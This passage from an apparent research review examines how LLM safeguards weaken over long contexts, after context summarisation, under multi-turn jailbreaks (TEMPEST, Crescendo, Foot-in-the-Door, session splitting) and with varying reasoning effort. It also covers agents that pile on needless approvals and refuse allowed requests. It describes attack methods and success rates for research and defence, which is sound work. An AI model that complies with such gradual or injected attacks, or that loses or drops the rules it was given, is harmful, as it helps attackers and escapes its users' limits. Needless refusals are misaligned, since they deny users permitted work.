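Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that the distance between the instruction and the model's first action matters. Tens of thousands of tokens separate the two when padding comes after the task, but not when it comes before. At the same total length, padding after the task reduced the performance of both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast more than padding before it did. Performance here means how much of the harmful task the models completed, not how often they refused. Distance from the request also can't explain the results of Kim and colleagues, who put the harmful question at the end, right before the reply.

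Another possible cause is that the model's attention is spread over more text. To produce a token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a request has *m* tokens, the padding has *N*, and each token of the request scores *s* higher than each token of padding. In the standard form of attention, the request's share of the total weight is

*m*·e^*s* / (*m*·e^*s* + *N*)

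If *m* = 50 and e^*s* = 100, the request gets 83% of the weight with 1,000 tokens of padding but only 5% with 100,000. For the request to keep 83%, each of its tokens would have to outweigh a padding token by 10,000 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. Real models compute many such sets of weights at every layer, and some can concentrate nearly all their weight on a few tokens, so this example shows only the direction of the effect.

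*LongGuard* (2026) provides evidence for this kind of dilution, though in guard classifiers, separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. When harmless text surrounded an unsafe passage, the classifiers caught 76% of unsafe samples at 250 tokens but only 25% at 32,000. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the space instead, the share caught fell only from about 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the harmless text rather than length itself, although repetition also gives a classifier more chances to detect the passage. A model's own refusals may not fail in the same way.

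Dilution should act gradually. In the example above, doubling the padding from 50,000 to 100,000 tokens reduces the request's share from 9% to 5%. Grok 4 Fast collapsed between those two lengths, which looks more like a threshold. One explanation Hadeliya and colleagues propose is that developers train models mostly on shorter sequences, so very long tasks are unfamiliar. If safety training uses short conversations, refusals could weaken before other skills do. The researchers tested none of these explanations, and doing so would require models whose parameters they could inspect.

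### Rules lost in a summary

A long task can also weaken a model's restraint indirectly, by filling the context window. The software around the agent then usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary, a process known as compaction. A rule that the user gave at the start stays in force only if the summary repeats it.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow a rule after their history is summarized. In nine scenarios, an agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then did unrelated work, then got a request that would break the rule. With the whole history in context, none of the seven models broke a rule. After the history was summarized once, they did so in 30% of cases. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6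 at 19% and GPT-5.4-mini at 41%.

The 30% figure depends on how short the summary is. Chen imposed a tight word limit, and in a separate test the violation rate was 7% with 300-word summaries and 28% with 15-word summaries. The type of rule mattered even more. Violations of arbitrary company rules rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6. Safety training leads models to refuse many requests that would violate such norms, even without a rule in the context. Summarising therefore threatens a deployment's own rules much more than the refusals that a jailbreak has to overcome.

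Two experiments indicate that omitting the rule, rather than shortening the context, causes the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary that omitted the rule, and never when he put the rule back. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern in four other domains, with loss of control in 87% of cases when the summary omitted the constraints and 0% when it kept them. Chen also found no violations when GLM-5.1 ran on the unsummarised history, but that history was only 5,900 tokens long, so the result is weak evidence of whether a rule holds across hundreds of thousands of tokens.

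An agent can break a rule after summarising its conversation, even when the user repeats the rule. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before summarising. Afterwards, when the user only asked it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the rule. When the user's next message repeated the rule, the number fell to 13. One summary had described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, and a distorted description like that can lead an agent to act even when the rule is still in its context.

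In one of the datasets that Wang and colleagues used, summaries kept about 90% of user constraints when the history was 10,000 tokens long and far fewer when it was 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length. Across all the summarisers and datasets, summaries of 100,000-token histories kept only 17% of constraints on average.

Stronger models do better, but they still lose rules over a long task. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating and let them keep working as their context was repeatedly summarized. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints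 that should persist. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first summary, so the loss of rules can't have caused this.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which the summaries kept 81% of the users' constraints. That is much better than 17%, partly because many of the constraints described the product, and summaries rarely omitted those. Requirements for what to build disappeared 6% of the time, compared with 36% for instructions on how to work and 37% for things to leave alone. An agent can often recover the first kind from the files it has written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Prohibitions may also weaken without any summary. Chen cites 2026 work by Gamage, who found that this happens as a conversation gets longer and attributes it to diluted attention.

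These losses matter for security because a rule such as "ask before sending anything" also limits what an injected instruction can do. Chen also showed that text an agent reads can make the summary more likely to omit a rule, so an attacker can cause the loss on purpose.

To keep rules from being lost in summaries, the software can store them separately and add them back after each summary. In Chen's main experiment, this added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a separate store kept over 90% of constraints. Rules in the developer's standing instructions are safer if the software doesn't summarise those instructions, as is the case in some agent frameworks. But when Chen added a fake operator message withdrawing the rule, agents broke the stored rule in 17% of cases. Labelling the rule as the operator's own reduced this only to 10%.

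### Caution that builds up

Agents can also become too careful. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section on keeping "caution from piling up", for developers whose agents ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. This behaviour is an effect of length only if the caution builds up within a session. Notes carried between sessions could produce the same behaviour if each new note adds a warning and nobody removes the old ones.

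Reluctance to do routine work differs from resistance to attack. An agent that asks permission for everything may even be less safe, because users who see dozens of needless prompts tend to approve them without reading. In a small example of misplaced caution from Chen's experiments, models refused 10% of allowed requests when the rule was somewhere in the full history. When the software restated the rule after a summary, they refused only 1% of allowed requests and still refused the prohibited ones.

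## Attacks spread over many turns of conversation

A multi-turn attack is a jailbreak spread over several messages. It works because the model's replies become part of the context for the next request. It doesn't need a long context window, since the whole exchange may take only a few thousand tokens.

### Why a conversation can succeed where one message fails

Suppose someone running a covert propaganda campaign asks a model for a campaign message, then for versions aimed at different groups, and finally for a schedule for posting them from dozens of fake accounts. A charity might reasonably make the first two requests. Only the third reveals the purpose, and by then the model has done most of the writing. Anthropic tests its models on scenarios of this kind. According to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the model helped with a campaign's legitimate messaging but declined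 to write the coordinated posting schedule.

In symbols, the model's reply at turn *t* is

*r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁)

where *q*ₜ is the new message and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. A filter that checks only *q*ₜ misses whatever the attacker has already established in *H*ₜ₋₁.

Earlier replies also influence later ones. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) points to several tendencies that an attacker can exploit. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have written, give recent text extra weight and drift away from their original instructions. The well-known Foot-in-the-Door attack is named after the psychological finding that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. The influence of earlier replies resembles many-shot jailbreaking, except that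 the model has written the compliant replies itself. But learning from examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because many multi-turn attacks take fewer than ten turns, and eight forged examples had almost no effect on Claude 2.0.

The attacker also learns from every answer. A refusal may reveal which part of the request caused it, and a partial answer shows which approach is working. Li and colleagues compared three versions of an automated attack, all with at most seven turns and the same number of retries. The first followed one fixed plan, the second chose among several plans based on their scores, and the third had a language model read the conversation and decide what to do next. Against GPT-4o, the three versions succeeded on 54%, 64% and 82% of harmful requests, respectively. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash, they succeeded on 27%, 34% and 47%. Part of the gain over the first version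 may come from having several plans to choose from.

### Four ways to organise an attack

Li and colleagues reviewed the literature up to August 2026 and found 45 multi-turn methods. They classify the methods by how the attacker distributes the harmful goal, and one can belong to more than one category.

| Category | What the attacker does | What a defender usually has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Starts with harmless or loosely related questions and moves towards the harmful one | The whole conversation |
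| Strategy refinement | Keeps the goal fixed and changes the approach, by plan or in response to replies | The whole conversation, though sometimes one message is enough |
| Trajectory branching | Pursues several versions of the conversation and uses what each reveals to guide the others | All the branches together |
| Session splitting | Asks for parts of the task in separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere | Several conversations, linked to the same person or goal |

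Nearly all the methods use escalation, refinement or both. Eight use branching. Only three split the task across sessions, so researchers know least about these attacks, which are the hardest for a defender to see.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes a test that resembles session splitting. In ten sessions, testers tried to obtain a working software exploit by asking for generic material and small, self-contained programs, without showing the model the target or the overall goal. Six sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers succeeded only with help from a second, less capable model, which supplied the steps that turned the material into an exploit. Requests that stated the goal openly triggered Anthropic's safeguards. Splitting the task got harmless-looking components from the model, but the testers still needed another way to do the part it would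 have refused.

### The TEMPEST attack on ten models

TEMPEST is a branching attack in which one language model writes the messages and another scores the replies. The program continues the promising conversations and drops the rest. Zhou and Arel, who invented it, reported success on 97% to 100% of harmful requests to three older models, including GPT-4. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (December 2025), Young ran the attack on ten newer models from eight developers, using the same 100 harmful requests for each. He allowed up to six branches per request and five turns per branch.

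The success rate in the table is the share of requests on which at least one branch succeeded. The last column is the average number of messages the program sent to the model for each request, calculated from Young's query counts.

| Model | Total parameters | Success rate | Messages per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 100% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 100% | 3.1 |
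| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 99% | 7.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 billion | 99% | 24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 97% | 13 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 billion | 96% | 33 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 billion | 78% | 80 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 billion | 73% | 80 |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | 55% | 43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 42% | 28 |

Against Mistral Large 3, the first message nearly always worked, so the result shows that the model is vulnerable to the way TEMPEST frames its requests, but not that a multi-turn conversation makes it more so. The last four models in the table are better evidence about persistence, because the attack had to send them dozens of messages for each request.

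Size did not predict resistance. The smallest model and one of the largest both failed every time, and the correlation between size and success rate was −0.12. But with only ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship. The models also came from different developers with different safety training, so the two GPT-OSS models, both from OpenAI, are a better comparison. The larger one did 5 percentage points better, which could easily be chance with 100 requests.

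Kimi K2 complied with 97% of requests and Kimi K2 Thinking with 42%, even though the attack on the thinking model used twice as many messages per request. Young attributes the difference to thinking, because the two models share an architecture and training data. But he lists them as separate models, and the additional training that developers give reasoning models could also have changed how they refuse. Cogito 2.1, the other model he classes as a reasoning model, complied with 96% of requests, so reasoning alone does not guarantee resistance.

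Young's main judge was DeepSeek V3.1, which also wrote the attacks and was one of the targets. In a sample of 500 conversations, a separate safety classifier disagreed with the main judge 106 times. Only DeepSeek V3.1 found harm in 74 of these cases, and only the classifier did in the other 32. If the classifier was right every time, the main judge overstated the success rate in that sample by about 8 percentage points. An error that large would not explain the 55-point gap between the Kimi models, but it could change the order of models with similar scores. The ten models tested include no flagship model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

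### The same request in one message or several

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 10,389 scripted conversations, each with two to six user messages, covering 2,665 harmful goals. The user messages are fixed in advance, so the benchmark measures how well gradual scripts work when the attacker doesn't adapt to the model's replies.

With one attempt per script, GPT-4.1-mini gave a harmful answer to 75% of the scripts according to one automated judge and 80% according to another. The judges disagreed widely on some other models, such as a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for which the rate was 83% according to the first judge and 27% according to the second. When people checked a sample of that model's replies, the first judge had marked 60% of the harmless ones as harmful, and the second had agreed with the human reviewers only 13%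 of the time. The figures for GPT-4.1-mini are more reliable because both judges agreed with people at least 79% of the time.

Song and colleagues compared conversations with single messages by having a separate attack generator write single-message jailbreaks for the same harmful goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single messages worked least well, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

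However, the benchmark's design favours the multi-turn conversations. The researchers generated scripts automatically, tried them on several open models, and kept those that succeeded in at least three quarters of the model-judge combinations. They then trained the script generators on the scripts they had kept and repeated the process. The single-message jailbreaks came from a different generator and did not go through this selection. The harmful goals also differ between the two-turn and six-turn groups, which may partly explain the growing advantage.

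A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix avoids the selection. Song and colleagues took 50 harmful requests unlike those in the benchmark and, without further training their generators, used them to turn each request into longer conversations. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Target model | Original single message | 2 to 6 turns | 7 to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
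| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The conversations still did better, but only by 3 to 13 points. Beyond six turns, the success rate rose slightly on two models and fell on the third. This test may understate what long conversations can do, because the generators were trained on scripts of at most six turns and their longer scripts strayed further from the original request. With only 50 requests, an 8% success rate for single messages represents four successes.

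### Extra turns or extra attempts?

A conversation of five turns gives the attacker five chances to find a wording that works. These extra attempts might account for its entire advantage over a single message, with no contribution from the order and context of the messages. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time with one message. If five independent attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. This calculation tends to overstate the result, but the two figures are close enough that the 86% does not prove that order or context helped.

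If an attack spread over many turns works only because each turn is another attempt, making a model better at refusing single messages will protect it in conversations too. If the order of the messages matters, developers also have to train and monitor the model on whole conversations.

MultiBreak gives multi-turn attacks extra attempts while the benchmark is being built. In every round, the generators wrote three scripts for each unsolved goal, and only the scripts that worked went into the collection. The comparison therefore sets the best of many conversations against single messages that were not selected this way. In the comparison, each script gets a single run and cannot react to a refusal, but repeating the conversation also helps. On Llama 3.1 8B, MultiBreak's success rate rose from 68% with one run per script to 94% with ten.

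In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much five multi-turn attacks depend on the number of attempts. They first ran each attack as originally designed, with up to 50 exchanges per harmful request. Then they allowed at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. They also checked how many successes remained when three judges had to agree. The results below are for GPT-5, as shares of 159 harmful requests.

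| Attack | Original limits, own judge | Stricter limits, own judge | Original limits, three judges | Stricter limits, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

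Three of the attacks lost between 43% and 57% of their successes under the stricter limits, which supports the objection. Crescendo, which moves gradually from harmless questions to harmful ones, lost none. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate depended far more on the choice of judge than on the number of attempts, and its headline figure of 71% fell to 12% when all three judges had to agree. Zhang and colleagues also found that running Crescendo repeatedly, with only random variation between runs, eventually worked about as well as trying a list of deliberately different strategies. This too suggests that repetition can replace much of the skill in these attacks. But even the stricter limits allow several messages and retries, and the experiment did not include a comparison with ten separate single-message attempts.

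Li and colleagues came closer to such a comparison. They sent 100 harmful requests to four models in three ways: once directly, up to ten times in slightly different words, and at the end of a gradual Foot-in-the-Door conversation of up to ten turns.

| Target model | Direct request | Reworded repeats | Gradual conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
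| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request barely helped, while the gradual approach worked far better on every model. Li and colleagues conclude that the way a conversation is organised contributes to the attack's success beyond its length and the number of queries. However, the attacker repeated the request within one conversation, so the model could see its earlier refusals. If models try to stay consistent with what they have written, those refusals would make another more likely. Starting a new conversation for each attempt avoids this problem. For GPT-4o, ten independent attempts, each with a 12% chance of success, would succeed at least once 72% of the time, about the same as the 71% for gradual conversations. The real figure for fresh attempts would probably be lower, but nobody measured it. The experiment also relied on a single judge, and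 in tests by Zhang and colleagues, the results for Foot-in-the-Door depended on the choice of judge more than those for any other attack.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns the same and changed only the preparatory questions that came before the harmful request. The questions became steadily more harmful, came in a jumbled order, or stayed mild throughout. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with the rising order, 48% with the jumbled order and 46% with mild questions only. On Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 72%, 66% and 48%. The rising order beat or tied the others on all seven models. These results are harder to explain by the number of attempts alone, because the order would make no difference if each turn were just another attempt. However, the models were small and older, and the test used 50 harmful requests.

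Together, the experiments suggest that extra attempts explain much of the reported advantage of multi-turn attacks, but not all of it. To measure the rest, researchers would need to give the same attacker the same number of messages in one conversation and in separate ones, and have the same judges score both.

### How Anthropic tests conversations

Developers run their own multi-turn tests before releasing a model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's policy experts wrote descriptions of invented users, each with a personality, a goal and a set of tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then played these users. A conversation counts as appropriate only if the tested model behaves well throughout. If errors were independent, a model that responds appropriately on 99% of turns would pass only about 90% of ten-turn conversations.

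The next table compares the new model with its predecessor, Mythos 5. Both ran without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and without the additional safeguards used in the public product. Anthropic sells the new model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ only in those safeguards.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in one message, all areas | 97.1% | 94.7% |
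| Child safety, one message | 100% | 99.9% |
| Child safety, conversation | 89% (± 5) | 84% (± 6) |
| Suicide and self-harm, one message | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversation | 54% (± 14) | 60% (± 14) |

The failure rate on single messages nearly doubled, from 2.9% to 5.3%. Anthropic found the results for conversations comparable overall, although the new model did worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. A developer who tested only single messages would have noticed that the model failed more often overall, but not which topics had become riskier in conversations. In the self-harm tests, the score rose for conversations and fell slightly for single messages, but the rise is well within the margin of error and the drop is only just within it.

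Some conversations count as failures even though no attack succeeded. In the self-harm tests, which concern users who may be in danger, a model can fail by giving poor advice as well as by providing dangerous information. Each area has its own grading rules, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas. The system prompt on Anthropic's public site, claude.ai, raised the self-harm score for conversations from 60% to 94% and the child-safety score from 84% to 100%.

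Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts and found two recurring weaknesses. The model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat more likely than Mythos 5 to accept a justification for a harmful request. For example, it voiced an extremist character when the user called the task a historical exercise. Gradual attacks exploit both recurring weaknesses, and a single-message test can't detect when the model relaxes a limit three messages later.

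Results also differ between Anthropic's other 2026 models. In its June system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations, except that its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable when the aim was to reduce harm. Scores from different cards are not directly comparable because Anthropic keeps revising the tests. For Fable 5.1, it replaced its influence-operations test with a new one of 16 scenarios and began counting partial help as harmful.

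The new influence-operations test has ten conversations per scenario, and Anthropic reports a per-attempt rate, the share of all conversations that went well. The share of scenarios with at least one failed conversation would better indicate the risk from a persistent user.

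## How extra reasoning protects a model

In a multi-turn attack, the model's earlier replies help the attacker. The reasoning that a model writes before each reply can help it resist, because it can use that text to examine the request. In Young's TEMPEST tests, Kimi K2 Thinking complied with less than half as many harmful requests as Kimi K2, but the two may also differ in their training. Experiments that run one model at several levels of reasoning effort give clearer evidence, and they show that extra reasoning tends to help when the rule is clear and the harm isn't obvious.

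### Working out what a request means

A model without a chain of thought must begin its answer as soon as it has read the prompt, so its first few words largely determine whether it refuses. A reasoning model can first restate the request in plain terms, recall the rule that applies and compare the two. Each step is added to the context, so the next step can build on it.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example from o1, an early reasoning model. A user wrote a question in a simple letter-substitution cipher and told the model to answer without printing the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message and found a request for a payment method the police could not trace. It then went through OpenAI's policy on helping people break the law, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, and refused. A filter that searched the prompt for suspicious words would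 have missed the encoded request.

### Training a model to recall its rules

OpenAI trained o1 to reason in this way using a method it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches the model the text of a written safety policy. In ordinary safety training, the developer uses such a policy to grade replies, but the model never sees it and has to infer it from the grades.

The developer starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant part of the policy into the prompt and has the model write chains of thought and answers that refer to the policy, so nobody has to write example answers by hand. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters out poor examples. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards answers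 that follow the policy.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. When researchers train small open models on safety reasoning, the models often resist jailbreaks better but refuse more harmless requests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tests six such training methods. One of them, STAR-1, uses about 1,000 examples of reasoning about a safety policy. It reduced Qwen3 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 41.0%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 45.5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had already trained by deliberative alignment, STAR-1 instead raised compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 71.7%.

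Smaller models can also learn to reason about safety without applying that reasoning reliably. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones. The small models kept some of their original unsafe behaviour. But when the researchers drew eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had at first led to an unsafe answer led to safe ones more than half the time. When they picked the answer whose internal representation least resembled the original model's, attack success fell by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, though the models did somewhat worse on ordinary tasks.

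### OpenAI's experiments with o1

Zaremba and colleagues varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training the models against the attacks or warning them about the attacks. The success rate of the many-shot attack on mathematics problems tended towards zero as reasoning increased. They also tested an automated attacker, a smaller reasoning model that could revise its prompt up to 25 times after seeing why it had failed. On tasks with a clear right answer, this attacker also succeeded less often when the target reasoned more.

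In a harsher test, the attacker had access to the model's parameters and could replace words in the prompt with numerically optimised inputs, which no ordinary customer can do. More reasoning helped the model resist on nearly every task, although the attack still worked well with enough of these inputs.

The researchers also combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 harmful requests. They scored the models on the worst tenth of their responses to each request, as if the attacker knew in advance which jailbreaks would work best. Scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

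Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts per level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
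| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

An attack took about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. That is a useful gain, but far from the near-zero rates on the mathematics problems. With only 20 successes per level, the differences between the three middle levels mean little. The second row probably overstates the benefit because each level was tested on a different set of prompts. Those used at the lowest level had already succeeded against more reasoning, while those used at the highest had succeeded against less.

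In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a reasoning budget of between 100 and 16,000 tokens, making the model answer if it reached the limit and adding the word "Wait" to keep it going if it stopped early. As the budget grew, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. But Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of plainly harmful requests whatever the budget.

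### Unclear rules and wasted reasoning

The flat result for harmful requests matches the main exception Zaremba and colleagues found. When their automated attacker could reword a harmful request freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually began by removing the bad intent. In one case, it turned a request for help hiding a dangerous plan into a general question about online privacy. The judge compared the answer with the original request and counted the attack as a success, although the answer may have been acceptable under OpenAI's policy.

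More reasoning can't settle such a case if the policy doesn't. The same facts about privacy help both a journalist and a criminal, and the model receives only the reworded question. Some of these successes are therefore errors by the judge, while others reflect a limit on what a model can infer from a single message.

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a safe response:

1. The model can tell the parts of its context apart, such as instructions and data.
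2. A policy exists that says what to allow and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows the policy.
4. It can apply the policy to unfamiliar cases.

The experiments by Wu and colleagues show that reasoning helps with the fourth, but they did not test whether it helps with the others. Their models had an explicit instruction to ignore any commands in the data, so the policy was in the prompt. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, for instance because their developers trained them on attacked data. If so, reasoning strengthens the effect of earlier safety training but can't replace it.

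An attacker may also change how much a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made a many-shot attack more successful. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview. A developer can watch for unusually short chains of thought, and also for very long ones. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Hard or confusing prompts might cause both the long reasoning and the failures, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning made the attacks succeed.

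### Tests on newer models

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested whether reasoning helps a model notice harm that no single sentence reveals. They split each of 100 harmful requests into fragments, scattered them through the text of a book, and asked the model to describe the procedure the fragments implied. The table gives the share of responses from GPT-OSS-120B that did not fulfil the harmful request.

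| Length of the prompt | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments only | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

In the short prompt, nearly all the benefit came from moving to medium effort. In the long one, high effort added another 23 points, yet the model still gave a harmful answer more than a third of the time. Long context and low effort are therefore a particularly bad combination, at least for this model. (The paper also gives a low-effort average of 27% across all lengths, which is slightly too low to fit the two figures in the table, so one of the three must be wrong.)

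The effect of length also appeared in a closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For requests split into two fragments, the model at default settings responded safely to 84% when the prompt was short and 58% when it was 64,000 tokens long. It responded safely to every request that appeared in full, even at that length.

Fu and colleagues also read the chains of thought that the smaller GPT-OSS-20B produced for 16,000-token prompts and sorted its failures into two kinds.

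| Effort | Average chain of thought | Safe responses | Harmful, with the harm not recognised | Harmful, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

More reasoning effort mainly reduced failures to recognise harm, which fell from 73% of responses to 13%. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a model work out what a request amounts to. The model could understand the fragments, since it almost always assembled harmless procedures correctly from similar ones. Responses in which the model gave a warning but complied anyway fell only by half. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model received several questions at once, recognised one as unsafe, considered refusing it and then answered it.

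Other tests that varied reasoning effort found smaller or mixed effects. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Terra planted instructions that succeeded on 19.4% of attempts at low effort and 17.6% at high effort. The declines towards zero that Zaremba and colleagues saw may therefore not hold against an attacker trained against the target model.

False information in the prompt can still mislead a model that reasons more, because the model can accept a false premise and reason carefully from it to the wrong conclusion. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) found that one type of misleading text succeeded 39.6% of the time against GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 36.1% with medium reasoning. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rate rose from 37.5% to 54.0%, although reasoning made that model more accurate when nobody tried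 to mislead it.

The effect of reasoning also varies between models when there is no attacker. In robot-planning tests, *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) found that reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's safety score by 37.4 points but lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models by 4.9 and 12.5 points. DeepSeek's plans also became much more workable, so part of its gain may come from better planning rather than more caution.

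Comparisons on commercial services are also harder to interpret because the provider may run filters around the model. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) reports attack success rates against GPT-5 of 14% with minimal reasoning, 23% with low reasoning and 0% with medium reasoning. At medium reasoning, the service rejected most of the prompts with an error message before the model had written anything, so the 0% rate is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Between minimal and low reasoning, the success rate rose, although extra reasoning was expected to lower it.

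### Whether the reasoning makes the decision

A model that appears to deliberate about a policy in its chain of thought might already have settled on an answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this by having four open models write five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains, so what the model happens to write in its reasoning influences whether it refuses.

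The influence of reasoning on a model's answer can be arbitrary. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in a small Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often settled the outcome. For one request about identity theft, the model almost always complied when it began by "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, and always refused when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually over the chain of thought, as one would hope after deliberative alignment. The study covered only prompts where the model's answers varied a great deal, so its findings do not describe ordinary requests.

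Ri and colleagues studied a much wider set of prompts and found less deliberation. A simple classifier could use a model's activations at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Between 15% and 34% of reasoning chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but most switches had no significant effect on the answer.

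Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and it did not make any of the four models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three tended to comply more with both kinds of request. GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both, which suggests that whether reasoning makes a model more or less compliant depends on how the developer trained it to reason.

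These results are compatible with the large gains that Fu and colleagues measured. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that early predictability is not a defect when a request is obviously harmful, because further reasoning would add nothing. But when the harm is scattered across fragments or hidden in a coded message, the model has to reason before it can recognise it. Ri and colleagues also tested models of moderate size, and larger ones may deliberate more.

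### When an attacker can read or use the reasoning

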